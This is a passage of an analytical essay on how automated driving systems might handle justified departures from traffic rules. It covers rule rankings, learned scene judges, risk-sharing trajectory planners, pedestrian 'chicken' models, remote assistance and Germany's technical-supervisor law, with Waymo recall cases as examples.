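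A government that wanted a single national ranking could respond to this in two ways. It could allow the order to change with the situation, as Chang and colleagues suggest for ambulances, dense traffic and cars with weak brakes. It would then need a list of situations, and every car would have to recognise which one it was in. Or it could keep one order and improve the rules, for instance by ignoring a loss of clearance that somebody else caused. Chang and colleagues also mention this distinction between losses the car causes and losses others cause. It seems the better place to start, because drivers already understand fault.

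The government would also have to set the definitions. Chang and colleagues tried a different test for whether a car is on the correct side of the road, using its centre point instead of its whole body. This changed the rulebook's choice in 69 pairs, not many fewer than the 84 or so that it gained from separate rankings. Two manufacturers that followed the same published ranking but defined its rules differently could therefore differ about as much as if they had used different rankings.

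None of these results covers the blocked-lane case. Chang and colleagues left progress and comfort out of the comparison because of limitations in the dataset. They reasoned that including the lowest-ranked rules would not have worsened the results. Progress matters a great deal when a van blocks the lane, but the experiment did not test whether people would want a car to rank progress below staying on the correct side of the road. People watching a short video also don't feel the time pressure of someone who is running late.

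### Models that reason about the scene

In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA asked people directly whether human driving was reasonable in its context. They chose recordings that scored badly on a widely used set of rules for things such as lane keeping, progress and comfort. The annotators judged only 15.3% of the 33,577 two-second windows to be failures. The paper's examples of reasonable driving include crossing a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck.

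These figures show how often a fixed score penalises driving that people accept. They don't mean that 85% of illegal driving is reasonable, because a driver can score badly without breaking any law, for example on comfort when braking hard in an emergency.

Sun and colleagues used the judgements to train a vision-language model to decide which of seven rules matter in a scene. The score is then:

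score = sum of (relevance × weight × rule score) / sum of (relevance × weight)

Suppose three rules have equal weights, and a driver passing a van scores 1 for avoiding a collision, 1 for progress and 0 for lane keeping. The total score is 0.67 if all three rules are relevant, and 1 if the model sets the relevance of lane keeping to zero.

When people judged the driving reasonable but it scored badly on a rule, the training label marks that rule as not applying. The model therefore learns tacit exceptions from what people approve, but these can be too generous. Once lane keeping no longer counts, a car that goes a metre over the line scores as well on that rule as one that goes 20 centimetres over. In a rulebook, the lower-priority rule would still apply, so the car would have to choose the smaller breach.

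Sun and colleagues tested how often their method scored a reasonable piece of driving higher than a failure. On randomly chosen pairs, their larger model did so 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the fixed rules. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model without the special training, did so 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. When classifying driving as simply reasonable or unreasonable, the larger model was right at best 84% of the time, but labelling every sample reasonable would have been right 77% of the time.

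Anyone can check which rules produced a DriveJudge score, because the score depends on them. When a driving model produces both a trajectory and an explanation in ordinary language, the two are less closely tied. The model might write that it is giving way to a cyclist while its trajectory speeds up. Even if the explanation matches the trajectory, the stated reason may have had no influence. Suppose a car passes a van and the model explains that the van's hazard lights were on. Engineers can rerun the scene in simulation with the lights off. If the car still passes and the explanation still mentions the lights, the explanation is worthless. If the car passes and the explanation now mentions an empty driver's seat, there may have been two good reasons to pass, so the engineers must rerun the scene with the lights off and a driver in the seat.

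For *CASCADE* (2026), people annotated 2,066 clips of complex traffic, marking the vehicles, objects, lights and surroundings that directly influenced what the driver did. The annotators worked from recordings, so they had to infer these influences and could miss some, such as a passenger telling the driver that the road was clear. A model that learns from such annotations will give the reasons an onlooker finds plausible, which may not be the driver's reasons or the model's own.

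### Auditing the training data

If a car learns from human driving, one safeguard is to check whose driving it learned from. In their 2018 consultation, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether the datasets used to train automated driving systems should be audited to reduce the risk of bias. Of the 115 who answered, 69 (60%) were in favour. Others said it would be better to test what the trained system does.

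*Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) shows what an audit might involve. The researchers checked human driving in several public datasets against measurable criteria, including the distance between a car's outer tyre and a solid line. Their software flags drivers and scenes that cross a critical threshold, so developers can filter out undesirable behaviour before training.

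A filter like this would remove drivers who drift over the line. It could also remove the careful driver who crosses it to pass a stopped van, leaving the ADS with no examples of the manoeuvre to learn from. The scenes last 11 seconds, which is too short to show whether the driver waited a minute before crossing. In Sun and colleagues' data, deleting everything that scored badly would discard five or six reasonable pieces of driving for every failure. The British draft principle on comparisons with rule-following drivers carries the same risk.

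The respondents who preferred to test outputs have the stronger case when a regulator decides whether to allow a car on the road. Two developers can train on the same recordings and produce cars that behave differently, and a clean dataset does not guarantee a safe car. But testers can only try the situations they think of. An audit of the recordings might reveal that they contain almost no wheelchair users, or that every driver came from one city, and the testers would then know what to try next.

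## Limiting the risk a manoeuvre may put on other people

People who approve of a car crossing the line to pass a van are partly judging how much danger this puts others in. A planner can estimate that danger directly. Engineers usually define the risk to a person as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The developer then has to decide not only whether a rule permits the manoeuvre, but also how much risk it may add and who may bear that risk.

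The IEAI, an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, points out that ordinary driving raises ethical questions, because a car's choices about when to brake or how much room to leave expose some people to more risk than others. Public debate also often turns to rare dilemmas in which a car must hit one person or another. The everyday choices probably matter more, since a car may pass cyclists every day and never face such a dilemma.

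Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car driving between a lorry and a cyclist. If the car moves away from the lorry, its passengers are safer but the cyclist is in more danger. Passengers tend to prefer a car that puts their safety first, so a manufacturer has a commercial reason to make the car drive closer to the cyclist.

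### Estimating the risk to each person

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner designed to share risk more fairly. It generates and scores candidate trajectories as other planners do, with two additions. It estimates the risk that each trajectory puts on every nearby road user and includes that risk in the score, along with comfort and progress. It also sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and chooses only from the highest level that contains any. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level.

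The collision probability comes from a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path and the uncertainty around it. Harm runs from 0 for a collision that injures nobody to 1 for the worst possible injury. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated it from American crash records, using the probability of at least a serious injury. It depends partly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed:

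speed change of A = (mass of B / combined mass of A and B) × relative speed

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. The model also accounts for the angle, the point of impact and whether a vehicle protects the person.

The risk of a whole trajectory is the risk at its worst moment, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. A car that stays beside a cyclist for ten seconds can therefore have the same risk score as one that passes in two.

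### Sharing the risk out

Four ethical principles determine the cost of risk:

- The Bayes principle minimises total risk, which the planner measures as the average across all road users.
- The equality principle minimises the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- The maximin principle protects the worst-off person by minimising the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
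- The responsibility principle gives less weight to a person's risk if that person is responsible for it.

Geisslinger combines them in one formula:

risk cost = B × average risk + E × average difference + M × (greatest harm)^γ − (B / n) × sum of (r × risk)

B, E and M are weights, n is the number of road users, and γ scales the harm term down to a size similar to the other terms. Each person's r runs from 0, for no responsibility, to just under 1. The formula keeps r below 1 because a value above 1 might make the planner prefer manoeuvres that put a responsible person in more danger.

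Any of these principles can lead to a bad choice when used alone. In one of Geisslinger's examples, the first option is certain to cause two people the greatest possible harm. The second gives one of them a 10% chance of slight harm and leaves the other safe. A car following only the equality principle would choose the first option because both people face the same risk.

Even sensible methods of combining risks can favour different ways of passing a cyclist. In this invented example, a car can pass close to the cyclist or move out towards an oncoming car. Each risk is a probability multiplied by a harm, expressed in millionths.

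| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Car's passenger | 0 | 4 × 0.75 = 3 |
| Oncoming driver | 0 | 4 × 0.75 = 3 |
| Average risk | 2 | 2.33 |
| Average difference | 4 | 1.33 |
| Greatest harm | 0.6 | 0.75 |

A planner that minimises only total risk passes close to the cyclist. If it also considers equality, with more than one-eighth of the weight it gives total risk, it passes wide. A planner that follows the maximin principle also passes close, because a head-on crash would do more harm than hitting the cyclist. It does so even though the principle is meant to protect the worst-off person and the cyclist bears the largest risk in the table.

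Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) commented on the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo argued that some principles had been taken out of context and could directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The cyclist example supports the second point, though a planner can still combine conflicting principles if somebody chooses how to weight them.

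Geisslinger designed an online survey to find those weights. Participants answer nine questions, each offering two ways of distributing risk between two people. They see each person's chance of a collision and how bad it would be, but nothing about cars, which keeps them from simply siding with drivers or cyclists. The survey also leaves out who caused the danger and who benefits from the manoeuvre, and people may reasonably care about both.

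### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, their planner put much less risk on other people than the selfish one did, especially on pedestrians and cyclists. The risk to the car was similar.

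This result is weak evidence, because the planner was minimising the same risk estimates that the researchers used to judge it. The harm from simulated crashes is a more independent measure, and it was similar under both planners for other road users as a whole. There were few crashes, so this comparison is also weak evidence. The simulated road users did not react to the car, and the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

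Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the planner for estimating everyone's risk from the car's perspective. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have calculated that it has enough room to pull in, but the other driver does not know what the car is about to do. Their own planner therefore estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's next move. It can minimise the car's risk (which they call egoistic), other people's risk (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective).

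In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective planner accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for the car than the egoistic planner did, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car. In one merging scenario, the collective planner took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they could not. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of what people expect a self-driving car to do are at an early stage. Here too, the other vehicles did not react.

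In the blocked-lane case, whether the car passes the van can depend on whose risk its planner counts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that passing puts a risk of 2 in a million on each of three people: the car's passenger, an oncoming driver and somebody who may step out from behind the van. Waiting carries no risk but takes a minute, which the developer treats as equivalent to a risk of 3 in a million. A planner that counts only the passenger's risk will pass, because 2 is less than 3, but one that adds up everybody's risk will wait, because the total is 6. The passenger gets the whole benefit of passing and bears only a third of the risk, which is a good reason to count the other two people.

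### A maximum acceptable risk

The limit on risk applies however the developer weights the principles. In the cyclist example, a limit of 5 in a million per person rules out the close pass. A limit of 2 in a million rules out both passes, so the car stays behind the cyclist. If no trajectory is within the limit, Geisslinger and colleagues' planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises risk until one within the limit becomes available.

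A limit is easier to explain to the public than a set of weights, but someone has to choose it. Geisslinger and colleagues did not specify one. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) makes what it calls a first attempt to quantify the limit, by comparing self-driving cars with other kinds of transport. In simulation, lower limits reduced risk.

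Official texts tend to describe acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. A United Nations framework document forbids automated vehicles to cause "any non-tolerable risk", and the British government declined to put a numerical target in its 2026 draft principles. Neither document gives developers a figure for how much risk is acceptable when passing a cyclist.

A regulator could base the limit on human driving. Suppose a careful driver has one serious collision every two million miles and puts somebody at some risk twice a mile, say by overtaking or pulling out. The average risk of a serious collision is then 1 in 4 million per manoeuvre. Making that average the limit would ban many manoeuvres that careful drivers perform, because some are bound to be riskier than average. A higher limit would allow them, but developers might treat it as a target, as some drivers treat the police tolerance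 for speeding.

A limit per manoeuvre also does not account for repetition. If a hundred cars pass a cyclist on the way to work, the cyclist bears a hundred small risks, each within the limit. The combined risk could conflict with the British principle that roads should become safer for everybody, so a regulator would probably need to limit the total as well.

### Constraints or costs

Some moral views are difficult to express as weights, such as the view that the car in the earlier example must not endanger a bystander to save the sliding motorcyclist. The responsibility principle can discount the motorcyclist's risk, but braking was 100 times as likely to kill him as swerving was to kill the bystander, so a planner that minimises total risk will still swerve unless the discount is more than 99%. Anyone who would accept so large a discount really wants to prohibit the car from endangering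 the bystander.

*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) relates the choice between a cost function and a constraint to two traditions in philosophy. A cost function resembles consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. A constraint rules out some trajectories altogether, so it resembles deontology, which judges actions by duties and prohibitions. Gerdes and Thornton favour using both cost functions and constraints.

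One proposal makes avoiding collisions a constraint, in a strict order of priority: pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then objects. When the car cannot meet every constraint, each becomes a "soft constraint", which the planner may break, but with a very large penalty. The proposal uses constraints instead of calculating harm because a car's sensors may not identify people and objects well enough for precise estimates. It also repeats a warning that such calculations could penalise people for wearing helmets, since a car might hit a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without in order to do less harm in that crash.

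Gerdes and Thornton treat most traffic law as a cost, since human drivers already weigh it against safety and traffic flow. They simulated a car approaching an obstacle that blocks its lane. The car stopped and became part of the obstruction when the lane boundaries were hard constraints, but it passed the obstacle when crossing the centre line carried a low cost. They would set a low cost where the road permits overtaking and a high one where the car may not be able to see oncoming traffic in time. This fits the purpose of double white lines fairly well, but a developer who wants the car to pass a van on a road with those lines must set the cost low enough to allow it and high enough to prevent it on a blind bend.

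### Personal features

The German Ethics Commission's 2017 rules for automated driving set one firm constraint. Rule 9, as quoted in the University of York's response to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, bars "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". Geisslinger and colleagues follow this rule by leaving such features out of their planner's harm estimate, even though the same impact may injure an old person more severely than a young one.

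The German rule is harder to apply to predictions. Fox told the commissions that age might help a car predict how assertively a pedestrian will cross. Early research suggested that elderly people may be more assertive because they expect drivers to give way, he said, but he saw a serious danger of stereotyping. Yet a careful driver slows down for a small child near the kerb partly because the child is small, and if the rule prohibited that, it would make children less safe. The rule makes better sense as a ban on valuing some people's lives above others', which still allows a car to take extra care around anyone likely to step into the road.

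The developer FiveAI accepted that some groups might be safer than others, provided that every group met a minimum level of safety. This would allow a car to protect its passengers better than a cyclist, as long as the cyclist's risk stayed below a fixed limit. The equality principle would penalise any difference in risk between them.

### Playing chicken with pedestrians

A planner can avoid most of the risk of driving through a crowd by stopping, but is then open to Fox's objection that a car posing no threat would make no progress. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise suggested that pedestrians might dominate the road at the expense of such cars, and that cities might need new traffic regulations.

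Fox models the encounter as a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose a car and a pedestrian decide at the same moment whether to go or yield. Yielding costs 1 unit of delay. Going costs nothing if the other yields, but 1,000 if they collide. If the pedestrian goes with probability p, the car's expected costs are:

going: 1,000 × p

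yielding: 1

These are equal when p is 1/1,000. The pedestrian faces the same losses, so if each goes with probability 1/1,000, neither can do better by changing. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. If the pedestrian knows that the car will always yield, she can go every time and lose nothing, while the car always waits.

Fox concludes that a car must pose a "credible threat" of a collision or some other penalty. He expects the car to carry out the threat extremely rarely, but thinks its software must include some small probability of doing so.

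In the invented game, the threat does not help the car on average. The car's expected loss is 1 whether it plays the mixed equilibrium or always yields, while the threat raises the pedestrian's expected loss from 0 to 1. The car gains only if it can see her hesitate before it goes. Fox's fuller model, Sequential Chicken, allows for this by having both sides choose between slow and fast over a series of turns. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, and once one slows while the other keeps going, the one that kept going passes first.

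Carrying out the threat would also kill or injure people. In the invented game, neither side yields in one encounter in a million. A person who has ten such encounters a day would collide about once every 270 years, but a fleet that has a million a day would hit somebody about once a day. Each collision would result from the developer's decision to program the car not to stop, and the developer could hardly defend that decision in court.

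The threat may not need to involve injury. If the penalty is the discomfort of having a car come too close, set at only 3 units, each side goes one time in three. Both then go in one encounter in nine, which produces many awkward moments but no injuries, provided the car can always stop in time.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the Sequential Chicken model with a real vehicle, which used the model to choose its speed. Each of 27 volunteers crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle in 43%. The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best on the assumption that they considered ending up in the same small space as the vehicle no worse than losing 3 seconds. People would presumably give up far more than 3 seconds to avoid being run over, so the participants may have been avoiding discomfort.

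The pedestrians also had little to fear, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second (less than half a mile an hour) and a person on board could cut the power. The power was cut three times, and the pedestrians involved said they had deliberately been testing the operator. The experiment suggests that a vehicle can get pedestrians to give way in some encounters without a serious threat of injury, but it doesn't show that the same method would be safe at normal speeds. A small penalty also works only on people who notice the car.

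There is not enough evidence from real streets to support the argument. Soni and Fox claim that people quickly learn to push in front of automated vehicles, citing a video analysis by Madigan and colleagues (2019). People deliberately obstructed the driverless minibuses mentioned earlier only about once every three hours, which is a nuisance but hardly stops a service. The problem might be worse on busier streets, and people may become bolder as they get used to the vehicles.

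Respondents to the commissions' consultation suggested other ways to keep cars moving. Apollo Vehicle Safety proposed increasingly loud alerts or, to provoke debate, spraying water ahead of the vehicle. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers suggested routing cars away from crowds, which seems best for football matches and demonstrations, though it won't help a car whose passenger lives on a busy shopping street. Others wanted to make obstructing an automated vehicle an offence. A group of local rights-of-way officials objected that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk in the carriageway.

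Fox also told the commissions that a car maker with an assertive, masculine brand had shown some interest in matching its cars' behaviour in these encounters to the brand. If manufacturers may choose how readily their cars give way, pedestrians could lose priority without a government decision. A city could instead give pedestrians priority on particular streets, as the bus operators' body CPT suggested, and a car that waited there for ten minutes would be following the city's policy.

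## Stopping or asking a human when the rules run out

Every method so far requires someone to settle a judgement before the car meets the situation. A developer can avoid some of that work by keeping the car out of such situations, making it stop, or having it ask a person. Someone still makes the judgement, but it may be a different person at a different time.

### Keeping the car out of the situation

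A manufacturer defines its own ODD, so it can leave out whatever its ADS handles badly. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's taxis kept passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, which is illegal there. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating at times when children usually travel. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. According to Education Week (2026), the Atlanta school district made a similar request.

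An exclusion like this is practical because school buses keep to a timetable. Delivery vans do not, so a British manufacturer would have to exclude every road with a solid centre line to keep a car out of the blocked-lane case. That might suit a shuttle on a fixed route, but a taxi service would have to turn away anyone who lived on such a road.

The car also has to recognise the situations it is meant to avoid. In July 2026, Waymo recalled software that could take its cars into freeway construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or did both. Even a well-chosen ODD will contain surprises, so the ADS needs a way to respond to them.

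### Stopping

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated driving system tries to reach when it cannot continue safely. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven American operators by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes it as typically pulling off to the side of the road. The remaining risk depends on where the car can stop, and is much lower in a lay-by than in the middle lane of a motorway.

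Deciding when to stop also takes judgement, because someone has to specify how deep floodwater must look before the car stops. In May 2026, Waymo recalled software because a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

In the blocked-lane case, an ADS that stops behind the van lengthens the obstruction by perhaps 7 metres. Passing it at 15 mph then takes about one second longer, during which an oncoming car at 60 mph covers another 27 metres. The next driver therefore faces a harder judgement than the one the developer avoided. If the next vehicle is another driverless taxi, it may stop as well.

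The stop usually ends when the van's driver comes back. If the van has broken down, the car needs help. Motional, one of the seven operators, may send staff to the scene when it cannot resolve a problem remotely.

Sometimes a car stops in a bad place and has to move again. After the Santa Monica collision, the taxi stopped in its lane, and the NTSB reports that a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the taxi to the kerb. Waymo has also built a tool for cars that stop in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering fixed, until it is out of the traffic. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that it had never used this tool outside training.

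### Leaving the decision to the person in the car

The Metropolitan Police and some other respondents told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that the person in the vehicle should make any decision to depart from the law. Under this approach, the ADS stops behind the van, and a human takes the wheel, crosses the line and is responsible for doing so like any other driver. Nobody has to code the exception, and the police can still choose to overlook the crossing.

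The commissions had proposed a "user-in-charge", a role that would suit this approach. The user-in-charge would take over in planned circumstances or after the vehicle has stopped, but is not the driver while the ADS is engaged. In the blocked-lane case, this person could personally look for the man with the parcel.

The approach fails when nobody in the car can take over. A driverless taxi may be empty, or its passenger may be drunk, asleep or unable to drive. A passenger who has only booked a ride can hardly take responsibility for breaking the law. The commissions were also inclined to regulate remote operators separately rather than treat them as users-in-charge. A taxi company therefore has to prohibit every departure from the rules, program the acceptable ones into the car, or find somebody outside the car to decide.

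### Asking a person somewhere else

Remote assistance is advice or permission from a distant human while the ADS keeps doing the driving. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the operators' letters to Senator Markey describe much the same procedure:

1. **Trigger.** The software sends a request when a human's view of the situation might help. Waymo's assistants do not watch particular cars and wait for trouble. At Motional, the car has usually stopped or slowed right down by this point.
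2. **Question.** The request may be a question, such as which lane some oddly placed cones are meant to close. A Motional car sends a proposed plan.
3. **View.** Waymo's assistants see live feeds from the outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. They can also rewind the feeds.
4. **Answer.** The assistant answers the question, tells the car to use a particular lane, approves its plan or proposes another path.
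5. **Execution.** The ADS checks the answer against its current sensor data before acting, and may delay or reject it. Waymo gives the example of a car that put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Waymo adds that its software resolves most questions before anyone answers.

The operators differ in how much a remote person may do.

| Operator | The most a remote person can do |
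|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice outside the car's pre-approved behaviour |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Propose a path, or prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path |

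In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, which presumably include a stopped van. By 2026 the share was about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane-changing and avoidance. It did not give the number of sessions, so there may still be many of this kind. But Motional seems to have used people for this judgement until it could build more of it into the software.

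Suppose an ADS stops behind the van and asks a person watching through the car's cameras whether the van is parked. She may well answer this better than the software, because she can make sense of the clues that a driver on the spot would use. She is less help with the oncoming traffic, because the cameras don't let her see round the bend either.

Her answer also arrives late. Operators reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, which hardly matter to a stationary car. The time she takes to look and reply matters more. If she takes ten seconds, an oncoming car at 60 mph travels nearly 270 metres in that time. The ADS therefore has to check for a gap itself when it pulls out, and can rely on her only for facts that change slowly.

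British law also requires the crossing to be necessary, so somebody has to decide how long the car should wait. If assistants use their own judgement, the car's behaviour will depend on who picks up the request. If the company tells them to approve the manoeuvre after three minutes, it has still written a rule, but in a staff manual. Outsiders would find it hard to discover which approach a company uses. Waymo treats its internal manuals as confidential, and all seven operators refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their assistants intervene.

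In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that Waymo's assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. Waymo insists that they only advise. "Advice" seems a fair description of telling a car which lane the cones close, but a poor one of approving a manoeuvre across a solid line, since the car would not have crossed without the assistant's decision.

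### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving gives the remote person a legal role, that of "technical supervisor". The law added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act, covering vehicles that drive without a human driver in approved areas. When it was still a draft, the law firm Rödl & Partner explained that the supervisor could only release or specify manoeuvres or deactivate the vehicle. Under the draft, the firm said, the vehicle would plan and carry out all the driving itself.

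If a vehicle could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law, Section 1e requires it to put itself into a minimal risk condition, propose manoeuvres that would let it continue, and send the supervisor data for judging the situation. It then waits for the supervisor's release. Section 1f, which the Bundestag (the German parliament) amended before passing the law, requires the supervisor to assess the proposed manoeuvre and release the vehicle for it if the data allow an assessment and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety.

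If a van blocks a lane in Cologne and passing it would be illegal, the ADS stops, proposes to cross the line and sends its pictures to the supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. This is an elegant way to handle tacit exceptions. The legislature accepted that a vehicle will sometimes have good reason to break a traffic rule, and it chose who should decide instead of trying to list the reasons.

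The procedure still relies heavily on the supervisor, who has to judge whether a road is safe when she sees it only through the car's sensors. It is also too slow for an emergency, since a car that is about to hit a child cannot make a proposal and wait for an answer.

The law requires the supervisor to be a natural person. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, asks the government to let a company fill the role and assign operational tasks to its staff, so that fleets can grow more easily. A company could share out the requests more efficiently, but a named individual makes it clearer who allowed the car to break the rule. A company that took over the role should therefore at least have to record who approved each manoeuvre.

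### School buses and a wrong answer

In the school-bus cases, the software made some of the wrong decisions and a remote assistant made at least one. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its far side while children were getting off.

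In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars had been setting off too early. Its engineers had designed the automated driving system (ADS) to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus then calculated that they might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

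This was partly a mistake in ranking, because the software put getting out of a bus's way above staying stopped for it. The features that avoid impeding priority vehicles predated the August release, but they caused this behaviour only after the prediction software changed. A bad ranking can evidently go unnoticed until the two rules conflict.

By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

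The update did not end the violations. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The software sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

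The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the assistant's mistake. Senator Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence might have contributed. A slow connection seems unlikely to be the main cause, since the car had already stopped for the bus and the bus's arms were still out when the car left. The assistant was not one of Waymo's overseas staff, but the NTSB does not say whether they had an American licence.

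Senator Markey's office also argues that the incident casts doubt on the operators' assurance that their cars will reject dangerous advice. It does, at least for advice of this kind. An ADS can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it could not confidently resolve itself. Waymo could require the car to stay put unless the software and the assistant both determine that the signals are off. Some cars would then wait too long, but protecting children easily justifies the delay. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that investigators are examining another case, from 25 March.

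### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion in some places. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

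Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car that could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and Waymo's staff had to retrieve it after the rest. The total of 1,593 overstates the problem at dark signals, because it also includes stops for ordinary reasons such as heavy traffic.

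A small team can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the fleet at 3,000 cars, with about 70 assistants on duty at any moment, or one for every 43 cars. Suppose each request takes an assistant 20 seconds, so the team can answer 210 requests a minute. If every car asks for help once every half hour, the team receives 100 requests a minute. If a power cut then turns off traffic lights and 800 of the cars start asking every two minutes, the total rises to about 470. More assistants would help, but a company will not want to pay hundreds of people to be on duty in case of a power cut.

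Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the gridlock might mean moving particular cars first. An assistant who handles one car's question at a time may not see which car to move first.

Waymo responded by reducing the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer requests. An alert also warns staff when requests about failed signals suddenly increase. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new. The checks became a hazard as the service grew, so the company gave more of the decision back to the software.

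Stopping can be especially dangerous when emergency crews need the road. During the blackout, first responders took at least two Waymo cars out of automated mode and moved them by hand. Waymo told the regulator it could not speculate about the crews' wider experience, so we cannot tell from these two cases how much time the crews lost. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) concludes from a shooting in Austin that remote supervision has limits when vehicles or the public need urgent intervention.

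California's rules on emergencies address part of this problem, but a crew still loses time if it has to contact a company or move a car itself. A careful human driver who sees an ambulance behind her can creep onto the kerb in a few seconds. An ADS that has to stop and ask an assistant first may hold up the ambulance for longer, even if the assistant gives the right answer. A developer who wants the car to make way promptly therefore has to decide beforehand when it may mount the kerb.

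## Who sets the parameters and how violations correct them

At present, the engineers who build a car mostly decide when it may mount a kerb to let an ambulance pass. A government can set some of the parameters for such decisions before cars reach the road, but then it has to guess which situations will matter. It can instead wait until cars break rules and make the developer change the software, but by then some ambulances will already have been delayed.

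### A digital highway code

Under the proposal for a digital highway code, regulators and developers would agree on parameters and publish them in a form that software can read. In 2018, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked how regulators and developers could best collaborate on such a code. Of the 93 respondents who answered the question, 41 argued for more collaboration and 4 argued against it. The other 48 discussed the code without focusing on who should write it, so the count is better evidence of little opposition than of majority support.

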